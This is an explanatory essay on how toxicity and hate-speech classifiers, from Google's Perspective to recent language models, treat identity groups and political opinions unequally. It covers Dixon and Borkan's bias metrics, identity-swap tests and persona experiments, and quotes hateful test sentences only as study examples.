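Information about speakers can change human judgement, as it did when Sap and colleagues told annotators a tweet's likely dialect. A classifier given the same information might also fail to flag real abuse.

A user's profile might add little information, as an invented example shows. Suppose a classifier flags all 1,000 posts containing a slur, of which 200 are harmless uses by members of the targeted group and 800 are attacks. In their profiles, 30 per cent of the harmless writers and 5 per cent of the attackers say they belong to the group. Some of those attackers are lying, and others are hostile to members of their own group. If the site exempts everyone who mentions the identity, it restores 60 harmless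 posts and 40 attacks, while the other 140 harmless posts stay down. A model that weighs the profile together with the text would do better than this exemption, but it would still have no profile evidence about people who don't state their identity.

### What context costs in privacy

Sabadin and colleagues concede that a system which reads whole conversations exposes more ordinary private speech to analysis. The loss of privacy depends on what the system reads. Reading the public comment that someone is answering reveals nothing new, but reading the history of a private chat is much more intrusive and affects every participant, including those who wrote nothing questionable.

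Using the speaker's identity creates a different problem. To excuse a reclaimed slur because a gay man wrote it, the site must know or guess that he is gay. If it guesses wrong, it will misjudge his post. Even a correct guess could put him in danger if it leaked. People who stay anonymous for their own safety would benefit least. If members of a minority have to disclose their identity before the site will treat their speech fairly, they carry a burden that other users do not.

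A site can intrude less on users by scoring the text alone and fetching more context only for posts that the classifier flags. This would help with counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and posts describing racism, where the usual error is a wrongful flag. But the classifier tends to miss implicit hate, and the site would not fetch context for the posts it missed. To catch more implicit hate through context, the site would have to fetch context for unflagged posts too, and nearly all of those are harmless.

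When a classifier wrongly flags a post, asking its author is often the least intrusive way to get context. A site can hold the post and let the author explain that the insult was a quotation or the slur was a joke between friends before a human moderator decides. Authors can then choose how much to reveal, but some will give up instead of appealing, and abusers can invent excuses.

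## Testing whether the group named changes the verdict

In 2017 Wired used Perspective to map the toxicity of online comments across the United States. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, read the article, tried the service and found that it gave high scores to sentences in which people described themselves as Black, gay or deaf. Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported a score of 87 per cent for "I am a gay black woman", 77 per cent for "I am a black trans woman with HIV", and a very low score for "I am a man". A news site using Coral's default threshold of 0.8 would have rejected the first sentence. The article's highest score, 95 per cent, was for "People will die if they kill Obamacare", a political opinion that named no demographic group.

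Jigsaw replied that it expected false positives while the system was still learning. Its own researchers had already noticed the problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes early models that gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

### How a harmless word came to raise the score

Roberts (2017), in *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, cites a person familiar with Jigsaw who blamed the training comments. Those that contained phrases like "gay black woman" often contained swearing or insults as well. Dixon and colleagues counted how often this happened in 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments. About 9.6 per cent of comments were toxic,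 so the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was

3% × 9.6% / 0.5% = 58%.

The last column of the table repeats this calculation for other words. The published frequencies are rounded, so the results are rough.

| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Toxic share of comments containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
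| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

A model that labelled every comment containing "gay" as toxic would therefore be right more often than not, so the shortcut that leads classifiers to flag reclaimed slurs worked for this word too. Sentences like "I am a gay man" were even more likely to be flagged because they are short, as toxic comments tend to be.

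According to a Google guide for developers, Jigsaw's team had audited the annotators' labels for accuracy, and the model did well on the test data. Neither check could have found the fault, because the labels were correct, since most of the comments really were abusive, and test comments drawn from the same discussions would have had the same imbalance. Much of the dialect bias arose because annotators had mislabelled harmless posts, but better annotators would not have corrected this fault.

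Google's guide also says that most training comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were toxic. In the Wikipedia data, this is true of "gay" but not of "muslim" or "black", so a classifier can evidently learn to falsely associate a word with abuse even when well under half of its uses are abusive.

### Rebalancing the data

Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing the affected words until comments with each word were toxic as often as comments in the whole dataset. Suppose 100 comments contain "gay" and 58 are toxic. Lowering the toxic share to the dataset's 9.6 per cent would take about 504 new harmless examples, for a total of about 604. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, so that short harmless comments would balance short abusive ones.

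Finding enough harmless comments would have been expensive, so the researchers instead took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were harmless. They checked 1,000 of these and found that 99.5 per cent were. They also trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages to test whether any extra text would have helped.

To test the models, they wrote simple templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]", and filled them with about 50 identity words to make 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then added up how far the false-positive rate for each word lay from the overall rate:

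false-positive difference = sum over all words of |overall false-positive rate − rate for that word|.

A model that treated every word alike would score 0. The false-negative difference works in the same way.

| Measure | Original model | Random extra text | Rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC area, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| ROC area, templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| False-positive difference | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
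| False-negative difference | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

The repair barely reduced overall accuracy, and the control shows that the choice of text mattered. But the repair removed less than a third of the false-positive difference. The totals are too large for one model and 50 words, so they probably add up all ten training runs of each model. If so, the average word's false-positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the repair and 10 or 11 points afterwards.

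The method also helps only with words the developer thinks of. Google later launched Project Respect, which *Fairness matters* (Hutchinson, 2018) presents as a response to models misreading positive uses of words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender".

### Three areas under the curve

The false-positive difference depends on the threshold, and each site chooses its own. Dixon and colleagues therefore also proposed pinned AUC (area under the curve), which needs no threshold and compares the comments about one group with a mixed sample of all comments. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) showed that pinned AUC fails when the groups in the test data have different shares of toxic comments, as they usually do in real discussions.

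*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) replaced the earlier metric with three ROC areas. Each is the chance that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one, but they differ in which sets of comments the pair is drawn from.

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that mention the group | 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.95 |
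| All other comments (the background) | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 |

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group. All nine pairs are in the right order, so it is 1. A low value would mean that the classifier can't tell abuse of the group from harmless talk about it.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative, where "positive" means toxic) compares toxic background comments with harmless ones about the group. Only six of the nine pairs are in the right order, so it is 0.67. A low value points to false positives for the group.
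- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic ones about the group. Here it is 1. A low value points to false negatives, meaning abuse of the group that scores lower than harmless talk about other things.

In this example, the classifier scores every toxic comment about the group above every harmless one, but it scores all of them too high. At a threshold of 0.55, it classifies every background comment correctly but wrongly flags two of the three harmless comments about the group. At 0.78, it no longer flags those two, but it misses two of the three toxic background comments. A tester who looked only at comments about the group would find nothing wrong.

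On the templates, Jigsaw's first public model separated toxic from harmless sentences well when both contained the word "homosexual", with a subgroup AUC of 0.98. But its BPSN AUC for the word was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with the word usually got a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it. In a later version built with the rebalancing method, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual", from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay", and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian".

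A smaller shift can leave all three areas at 1. Borkan and colleagues therefore added a measure called the average equality gap. For harmless comments it is

0.5 − the chance that a background comment outscores one about the group.

The gap for "black" rose from 0.26 in the first model to 0.32 in the later one. In the later model, a harmless sentence containing the word scored higher than a harmless background sentence about 82 per cent of the time, though it still scored lower than the toxic sentences.

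Borkan and colleagues then repeated the comparison on real comments. They collected 1.8 million comments and had people label 450,000 of them by the groups mentioned. The labelers also caught phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a search for identity words would miss. The bias was worse than on the templates. It was strongest for groups that people often attack online, including Black, gay and Jewish people, and weakest for men, Christians and Asians. Rebalancing clearly helped with short comments, where Jigsaw had added most of the new text, but made little difference across comments of all lengths. Results also did not improve for groups such as Black people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless examples.

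Later work on the same comments found a drawback that the templates did not show. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) rebalanced the training data without new text by giving more weight to comments from rare combinations of group and label. BPSN AUC rose for all eight groups tested, for example from 0.801 to 0.917 for gay and lesbian people and from 0.780 to 0.884 for white people. But BNSP AUC fell for every group where Surana could measure it, from 0.948 to 0.830 for white people and from 0.951 to 0.831 for Christians. The classifier had become less likely to overrate the toxicity of harmless comments about a group but more likely to underrate the toxicity of abuse of that group.

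The test set had too few toxic comments about Black, Muslim, Jewish, and gay and lesbian people to measure the second effect, so the downside of reweighting is unknown for the groups that most needed it. The reweighted model also scored a few harmless comments about these groups above 0.99, which the original model never did.

### Swapping the group and nothing else

An identity-swap test changes only the group named in a sentence, which removes the differences in subject and tone found between real comments about different groups. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reports such a test of Perspective, using 198 phrases in English, French and German. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32 per cent, and the same sentence with "a French man" scored 3 per cent. A sentence in which a gay man introduced his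 own story scored 30 per cent in English, 71 in German and 5 in French, so results in one language may not show how severe the fault is in another.

*Unintended Machine Learning Biases as Social Barriers for Persons with Disabilitiess* (2019) tested sentences that mention disability. Perspective gave "I am a person with mental illness" a toxicity score of 0.62, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a tall person" 0.03. First names can have a similar effect. ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* reports that Perspective gave higher scores to names such as "DeShawn". Jigsaw's explanation was that the model's vocabulary lacked those names, although it included names typical of white Americans.

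These tests compare scores. To compare verdicts, Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, use a measure called excess error. Take a set of T templates, each filled in with seven groups. Write e(t, g) = 1 if the classifier gets template t wrong for group g, and 0 if it gets it right. The excess error for g is

(1/T) × sum over all templates of [e(t, g) − average of e(t, h) over the other six groups h].

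One test template is "I really can't stand [group] like you", which should count as hateful whichever group it names. Hy4 Preview, a language model, labelled the version about trans people hateful but the version about women non-hateful. If it also labelled the other five versions hateful, it classified six of the seven correctly.

| Group named | Verdict | Error | Average error, other six | Excess error |
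|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Not hateful | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trans people | Hateful | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| Gay people | Hateful | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| Black people | Hateful | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| Disabled people | Hateful | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| Muslims | Hateful | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| Immigrants | Hateful | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

The last column always adds up to zero, so excess error shows only which groups a classifier treats worse than others. A model that missed all seven versions would have an excess error of zero for every group.

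### Four language models and the same 421 sentences

In September 2026 Wang and Song ran this test on four language models: Hy4 Preview, DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They used the 421 HateCheck templates that have identical wording for all seven groups, of which 325 are hateful and 96 harmless. They prompted the models for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason, but did not define hate speech.

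All four models did very well by the usual standard, with balanced accuracy between 0.953 and 0.966 on the whole suite. But changing only the group named changed Hy4's verdict on 10.5 per cent of the hateful templates, DeepSeek's on 6.2 per cent, GLM's on 2.2 per cent and MiniMax's on 0.9 per cent.

Most of these changes disadvantaged women. The table shows the excess false-negative rate (the excess error on hateful templates), with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

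| Model | Women | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 points (5.4 to 11.2) | 2.9 points (1.0 to 5.1) |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 points (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.8 points (−0.6 to 2.3) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 points (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 points (−1.0 to 0.7) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.6 points (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 points (−0.4 to 0.0) |

Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful templates when they named women and 15 when they named immigrants. Going by the published rates, it missed only three or four for the other five groups combined. In 2021, Röttger's team found a similar weakness on women in much older models trained specifically to detect abuse. Newer technology has therefore not removed the weakness, at least in these four models. All four come from Chinese companies, and Wang and Song did not test the leading American models.

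The models' stated reasons also differed between groups. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as "personal dislike toward a specific individual", but described the version about trans people as aversion to them as a group. In 22 of Hy4's 30 misses, the stated reason treated the sentence as personal or denied that it targeted a group, while the reason for at least one other version of the same sentence cited the group's protected status. The same contrast appeared in 9 of DeepSeek's 16 misses and 4 of GLM's 6. Language models' explanations often don't match the process that produced the verdict, so these reasons may not have caused the misses. They still matter to a human moderator who reads them when deciding whether to overrule the software.

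Three of the four models dismissed hostility to women as personal, even though the models generally counted personal abuse as hate speech. All four got the same 26 HateCheck sentences wrong. Of these, 24 were abuse of individuals or of targets without protected status, such as "You are human garbage" and "She should be killed". The models called these 24 hateful, but HateCheck does not. GLM called "She should be killed" hateful but dismissed "I really am just going to murder that woman" as hyperbole.

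### When a definition does not help

An operator might naturally respond by telling the model that sex is a protected characteristic. Wang and Song did this by adding HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex and gender identity, to the prompt. The excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4, from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek and from 1.6 to 1.5 for GLM. The falls for Hy4 and DeepSeek were small enough to be due to chance, although the definition may have helped a little. DeepSeek still labelled the murder sentence hateful for the other six groups but non-hateful for women, reasoning that it did not target the woman for belonging to a protected group.

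Adding the definition to the prompt raised Hy4's excess misses for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 now missed 13 sentences that it had caught before, on the ground that immigrants were "not listed among the protected groups". Wang and Song treat this as an error, but HateCheck's definition does leave immigrants out, although the suite tests for hate against them. A moderator who followed the text would have made the same decision. Meta's policy similarly leaves immigrants out of its lower tier of protection. An operator who puts a definition in a prompt should therefore name every group it is meant to cover and run the swap test again, because the results for women show that naming a group may not be enough.

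Even without the definition, Hy4 sometimes treated hostility to immigrants as political comment. It called "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" a legitimate remark on immigration policy. HateCheck labels the sentence hateful, like the versions about women or Muslims. Hy4's reading is partly defensible, because some countries reserve certain offices for people born there and people disagree about whether they should, whereas few openly defend barring women. But the sentence also claims that more immigrants in government will ruin the country, which goes well beyond a view about eligibility. Whether it counts as an attack or an opinion depends on the site's rule. The political reading also doesn't explain most of Hy4's 15 misses on immigrants. In 9 of them, its stated reason again either denied that the sentence attacked a group or treated it as a personal matter.

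Another fix is to adjust the scores and keep the rule. *When to Invoke* (2026) proposes FairToT, which uses prompts to make a language model's toxicity scores more consistent across groups without retraining the model. The paper contrasts scores of 0.88, 0.69 and 0.78 for three versions of a sentence, which suggest bias, with fairer scores of 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73. However, consistent scores can still all be wrong.

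### False positives once the wording is fixed

These newer models mostly lacked the fault that made Perspective notorious, which was flagging harmless sentences more often when they mentioned certain groups. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6 per cent of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 errors on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes for only some groups. On the templates that all seven groups share, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Most of the other apparent gaps in false positives also shrank towards zero on the shared templates.

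The comparison uses only 96 harmless templates, so 3.6 points amounts to three or four sentences, and the test could easily have missed a modest bias in the other models. A model with a small gap can also still flag harmless speech. MiniMax had the smallest gap for women but wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate to challenge it. Its error rates were similar whichever group the sentence was about, and excess error doesn't measure a fault that affects every group equally.

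The commercial services that platforms buy may be worse than these models. Those that Hartmann and colleagues audited tended to wrongly flag content that mentioned Black people, Jews, gay people or Muslims, even when it was only descriptive. They also missed coded hatred, especially when it targeted LGBTQ people or people with disabilities.

### Seven systems, 125 groups

None of Wang and Song's seven groups is political. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) covers 125 groups, including Black people, Christians, Boomers, Republicans, Marxists and anti-vaxxers. Each hostile sentence combines "all" or "some", a group's name and a hostile phrase such as "are a plague on society", and most also include an incitement. There are 7,668 hostile sentences for each group and, with the positive and neutral sentences, more than 1.3 million sentences in total.

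They scored the sentences with seven systems: the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, four general language models, and Perspective. Companies have since replaced most of these versions. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, for identical hostile sentences about two groups. It leaves out only Mistral Large, which averaged 0.739 for "woke people".

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
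|---|---|---|
| Mistral's endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

The highest and lowest systems' scores differed by 0.526 for "woke people" and 0.382 for Christians. The standard deviation across the systems was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. Scores varied least for groups defined by sexual orientation, race or gender, and most for groups defined by education or class and for interest groups such as animal rights activists. The prompt's wording is unlikely to explain much of this variation, because each language model gave very similar answers to ten different prompts in a trial run.

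Some of the spread comes from the systems' different scales. A Perspective score is the chance that a reader would find the text toxic, while the language models rated the severity of hate speech from 1 to 10. A 0.5 from one system may therefore be equivalent to a 0.7 from another. Comparing two groups within one system avoids this problem. OpenAI's endpoint stands out in this comparison because its average score was almost twice as high for Christians as for "woke people".

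That difference is not necessarily a fault. Religion is a protected characteristic under most hate-speech rules and being "woke" is not, so a hate score ought to be higher for attacks on Christians, as it was in all six systems in the table. But a site that forbids all abuse would want both groups treated alike, and a buyer who didn't check would get a system that protects believers much better than activists. On average, attacks on ideological groups scored 0.557 and attacks based on race scored 0.786. These averages can't show whether each system treats opposing political camps the same, which needs a separate test.

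Fasching and Lelkes also looked at the score at which each language model's verdict changed from "safe" to "flag", which varied by group. Mistral Large began flagging at about 0.4 for Christians and "woke people", about 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. Two texts with the same score could therefore get different verdicts depending on which group they were about. The two moderation endpoints appeared to use one cut-off for all groups, about 0.40 for OpenAI's and 0.63 for Mistral's, so any unequal treatment there had to come from the scores.

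Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, while Perspective and Mistral's endpoint averaged around 0.1. Mistral's endpoint scored praise of white nationalists and of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.02 and 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count the high scores as false positives. Many sites would disagree, since "All white nationalists are great people" praises a hateful movement.

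### How far to trust a swap

Fasching and Lelkes accept that their 7,668 test sentences, which share the same pattern, differ from real abuse, which is full of allusion, slang and misspelling. A classifier might treat groups equally on templates and unequally on real posts, or the other way round. Borkan and colleagues provide the best evidence on this point. They found that the same groups did worst on both templates and real comments, and that the bias was greater on the real comments. A gap on templates is therefore a reason to worry, but the absence of a gap is only weakly reassuring. VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity* also refers to reports of unequal treatment in a working system, saying that Facebook's software at one point detected comments denigrating white people more aggressively than attacks on other groups.

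A tester can get closer to real language by swapping the groups named in real posts. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used a language model to do this in Dutch. The model produced 15,175 altered posts when it chose the replacements itself and 21,562 when it had to choose from a prepared list of groups. The list gives the tester more control. But a real post may contain details that fit only the original group, so someone has to check that the new version still makes sense.

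Templates have this problem too, because swapping the group can change what a sentence means. "That woman" is the ordinary way to refer to a female stranger, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to a trait the speaker did not need to mention. A threat against "that trans person" can therefore reasonably be read as more hostile to the group, though both are threats. This could excuse some of the misses that Wang and Song found, but not all of them. Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which cannot be read as a remark about one person. People had also checked HateCheck's cases individually, so its labels do not simply assume that every version means the same thing.

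Fasching and Lelkes had no such check on their sentences, and the objection to their study is much stronger. "Need to go back to where they came from" is a familiar attack on immigrants and close to meaningless when said of Boomers. "Some Republicans are ruining our country" is everyday politics, unlike the same sentence about Asians. A system that scores these differently may be responding correctly to their meaning. More than a third of the incitements are also mild, such as a call to protest against the group, which is legitimate when the group is political. The study is therefore convincing evidence that the systems disagree, but weaker evidence of which of them is wrong. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the two researchers are now comparing the scores with human judgements.

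A difference in scores may not change any decision. In AlgorithmWatch's example, a Black woman's comment scored 0.32 and a French man's scored 0.03, so a site with a threshold of 0.8 would publish both. But if sarcasm added 0.5 to each score, only hers would be rejected. Some harmless sentences exceed the threshold without any sarcasm. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82 in an example that Jigsaw showed at the Data Council conference.

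The effect of a raised score also depends on how the site uses scores. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators review the highest-scoring comments first and publish comments only after reading them, harmless comments containing "gay" will appear sooner than others. The bias would then slightly help the people it silences on other sites. A tester should therefore run the swap at the site's own threshold and count changed decisions, as Wang and Song did, and keep the difference in scores as a sign of what could change at a lower threshold.

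## Testing whether political opinions are treated alike

To test whether a classifier treats political opinions alike, a tester has to change the opinion in a sentence and keep the group and tone the same, whereas an identity-swap test changes the group and keeps the claim. For example, "The country should admit more immigrants" and "The country should admit fewer immigrants" express opposing opinions, but they name the same group and are equally polite. A site that permits debate about immigration permits both, so a classifier that flags only one is reacting to the opinion or to a word that tends to go with it.

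As with dialects, real posts provide a less direct test, because the two political sides may also differ in their subjects, their swearing and the people they insult.

### Building the pairs

These invented sentences could start such a test.

| Subject | One opinion | The opposite opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | "The country should admit more immigrants." | "The country should admit fewer immigrants." |
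| Religion | "Schools should let teachers wear religious dress." | "Schools should stop teachers wearing religious dress." |
| Gender identity | "Women's races should include trans women." | "Women's races should exclude trans women." |

Adding "and anyone who disagrees is a moron" to each sentence gives an insulting version. Having one side shout "bigots" and the other "vermin" would be more realistic, but it would change the target as well as the opinion. Fasching and Lelkes found that attacks on ideological groups score lower on average than attacks based on race, so a difference in the verdicts could come from the target rather than the opinion.

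The words "fewer", "stop" and "exclude" are also more negative than "more", "let" and "include", which may affect a classifier's scores. The tester should therefore phrase each opinion in several ways, so that each side uses negative wording about half the time. For example, "Women's races should stop turning trans women away" uses negative wording to support inclusion.

The civil pairs work only if the rule clearly permits both opinions. Before January 2025, Meta's published policy and its unpublished instructions to moderators conflicted on calls to exclude people from sports, so the third pair would have had no agreed right answer. Policy proposals make safer test pairs than judgements about a group. "Islam is good for women" and "Islam is bad for women" are opposite opinions, but only one is hostile to Islam, so a classifier that scores them differently may be measuring that hostility.

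### Reading the verdicts

Suppose a site forbids insults, and a tester runs 100 civil and 100 insulting sentence pairs about immigration through four classifiers. The table shows how many sentences of each kind each classifier flags.

| Classifier | Civil, "more" | Civil, "fewer" | Insulting, "more" | Insulting, "fewer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 2 | 15 | 90 | 97 |
| C | 2 | 12 | 90 | 80 |
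| D | 40 | 40 | 41 | 41 |

Classifier A treats the two opinions alike. B flags more sentences from people who want less immigration, whether the sentences are civil or insulting. C flags six times as many civil sentences from people who want less immigration as from the other side, and it also misses more of their insults. Comparing only the totals would hide this, because C flags 92 sentences from each side. D treats both sides equally but is almost useless, because it barely distinguishes insulting sentences from civil ones.

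The tester should count only split pairs, in which the classifier flags one sentence but not the other, because pairs with the same verdict on both sentences provide no evidence about bias. Suppose that in 200 civil pairs the classifier flags only the "fewer" sentence 15 times and only the "more" sentence 3 times. If the opinion made no difference, each of those 18 splits would be equally likely to go either way, and a result at least as lopsided as 15 to 3, in either direction, would occur by chance about 0.8 per cent of the time. With only four split pairs, even a 4 to 0 result, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in eight. A good classifier will split few pairs, so testing it requires a large set of pairs.

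The tester should also report results for each subject separately. A classifier might be stricter with opponents of immigration and with supporters of trans athletes. These biases work against opposite political sides, so an average over both subjects could hide them.

The studies described below give only indirect evidence about whether classifiers treat political opinions alike, because none of them tested this directly. Some gave language models a political role to play, and others scored what politicians and broadcasters had said.

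### Language models with a political persona

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) tested whether giving a language model a political persona changes its judgments of hate speech. A persona is a short description of an imagined person that the model is prompted to play. The researchers started with 200,000 machine-written personas and had six open models answer the Political Compass Test as these personas. The test has 62 items and places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian. For each model, the researchers chose 100 extreme personas from each corner of the compass, 400 in all, and had the model judge the same texts or memes in every role.

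Adding a persona barely changed overall accuracy for most models. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, was right 80.8 per cent of the time without a persona and 81.3 per cent with one. The clearest exception was a small model that accepts images as input; its accuracy fell from 63.8 to 57.3 per cent.

The balance between missing hateful texts and wrongly flagging harmless ones did change. With libertarian-left personas, Llama 3.1 70B caught 83.5 per cent of hateful texts with a precision of 49.5 per cent. With authoritarian-right personas, it caught 73.8 per cent with a precision of 51.1 per cent. Combined with the share of texts each group of personas flagged, these figures imply false-positive rates of about 24 and 20 per cent. In a sample of 10,000 texts, the libertarian-left personas caught roughly 210 more hateful texts than the authoritarian-right personas and wrongly flagged roughly 310 more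 harmless ones. These differences nearly cancel out, so a company that monitored only accuracy would see a difference of one percentage point.

Qwen2.5-32B flagged 32.5 per cent of texts with libertarian-left personas, compared with 28.2 per cent with authoritarian-left personas and 29.1 per cent with authoritarian-right ones. Left-wing personas therefore did not consistently lead the model to flag more.

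Civelli and colleagues then gave the three text models 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. Annotators had labelled all the posts hateful. The table shows the share each model flagged when using left-wing and right-wing personas.

| Group attacked | Llama 8B, left | Llama 8B, right | Qwen 32B, left | Qwen 32B, right | Llama 70B, left | Llama 70B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 54.8% | 41.5% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
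| Liberals | 66.4% | 47.9% | 54.0% | 37.3% | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Republicans | 51.2% | 40.6% | 45.1% | 51.4% | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Conservatives | 56.2% | 42.0% | 43.4% | 50.9% | 53.9% | 61.6% |

The smallest model was stricter with a left-wing persona whichever group the post attacked. The two larger models were stricter about attacks on the persona's own side. To separate strictness from partisanship, take how much more often a left-wing persona flags attacks on Democrats than attacks on Republicans, and subtract the same difference for a right-wing persona. For Llama 70B this is

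(64.9 − 55.5) − (49.0 − 68.0) = 28.4 percentage points.

The figure is 11.7 points for Qwen and 2.7 for the small Llama. This fits Civelli and colleagues' suggestion that partisanship grows with a model's size, but three models from two families are weak evidence of a trend.

The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) says that models judged "criticism" of their own side more harshly. That wording is misleading because every post in this part of the study was labeled hateful. The experiment shows which side's abuse a model misses when it is given a partisan role. It included no permitted criticism of either party, so it can't show whether the same model would remove a contested opinion.

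### What a persona reveals about a model without one

A model that can play a partisan role isn't necessarily partisan without one. The table above compares left-wing roles with right-wing roles, so it doesn't show where a model's verdicts would fall with no role assigned. They might lie halfway between the two or closely match one of them.

The experiment is more informative about prompts. An operator who tells a model "You moderate a forum for conservatives" may only mean to describe the audience, but has also given the model a mild political persona. The Queensland results suggest checking whether such a line changes the model's verdicts on attacks against each party. The effect would probably be smaller with an ordinary prompt, since the researchers deliberately chose extreme personas.

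In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with and without personas. Changing the persona affected hate-speech detection only modestly compared with changing the model's size or the group attacked. It therefore makes sense to check model size and the group attacked first, though the persona's effect could be larger on political posts than on average.

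Other researchers have given models a political questionnaire without any persona and treated the score as a sign of how they would moderate content. Most of the models that Debevc and colleagues tested leaned libertarian-left on average, but the score depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, the language and the format of the answers. The questionnaire can also assign a political position to a model that ignores the questions. On a scale from −10 to 10, a model that always picked the first answer, "Strongly Disagree", would score 4.36 towards authoritarian. Random answers put a model at the centre on average, so the smallest models may look centrist only because they can't do the task.

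These faults matter less for the Queensland study, which used the questionnaire only to choose personas and then measured the moderation verdicts directly. They seriously weaken the argument that a classifier must be biased against conservatives because its underlying model scores as left-wing. Debevc and colleagues found that the effect of a political role varied by task and dataset, with no simple link between a corner of the political compass and a particular bias.

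There is better evidence that a model's political leanings can affect moderation even when it isn't given a persona. According to Civelli and colleagues, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that models acquire political leanings from their training text, and that these leanings lead them to treat identity groups unequally in later tasks. Debevc and colleagues note that those tasks included detecting hate speech. Feng and colleagues altered what a model had learned, so their work comes closer than role-play experiments to explaining ordinary behaviour. But they studied how models treat groups more than how they treat opinions.

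### Safety training and resistance to personas

Developers usually train language models to refuse harmful requests, but some people distribute "uncensored" versions with little of this training. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) compared how well the two kinds of model judged hate speech when given political personas. The models with more safety training scored 69.0 per cent on the study's strict measure of accuracy, and the uncensored ones scored 64.1 per cent. This contradicts the expectation that uncensored models would judge hate speech more objectively because nobody has taught them what to disapprove of.

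The lead was about three times as large in the preprint, where Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025) reported 78.7 per cent for the models with more safety training and the same 64.1 per cent for the others. The published version also makes a more cautious claim about the cause, attributing the results to the models as people deploy them, since the two kinds may differ in more than their safety training.

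The uncensored models changed their verdicts to suit a persona more readily than the others did. The other models are therefore a safer choice for an operator who worries that a stray political phrase in a prompt will sway the verdicts. But a model with stable verdicts can still be biased. If it flags "The country should admit fewer immigrants" under every persona, it is removing a permitted opinion every time. The preprint recognised this danger when it called safety training "a strong ideological anchor".

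All the models in the study also had trouble with irony and were too confident in their answers. An operator who sends only low-confidence verdicts to human moderators would therefore miss many of the mistakes. Irony is common in political argument, so errors caused by irony could well be more frequent there than in other posts.

### Scoring politicians and broadcasters

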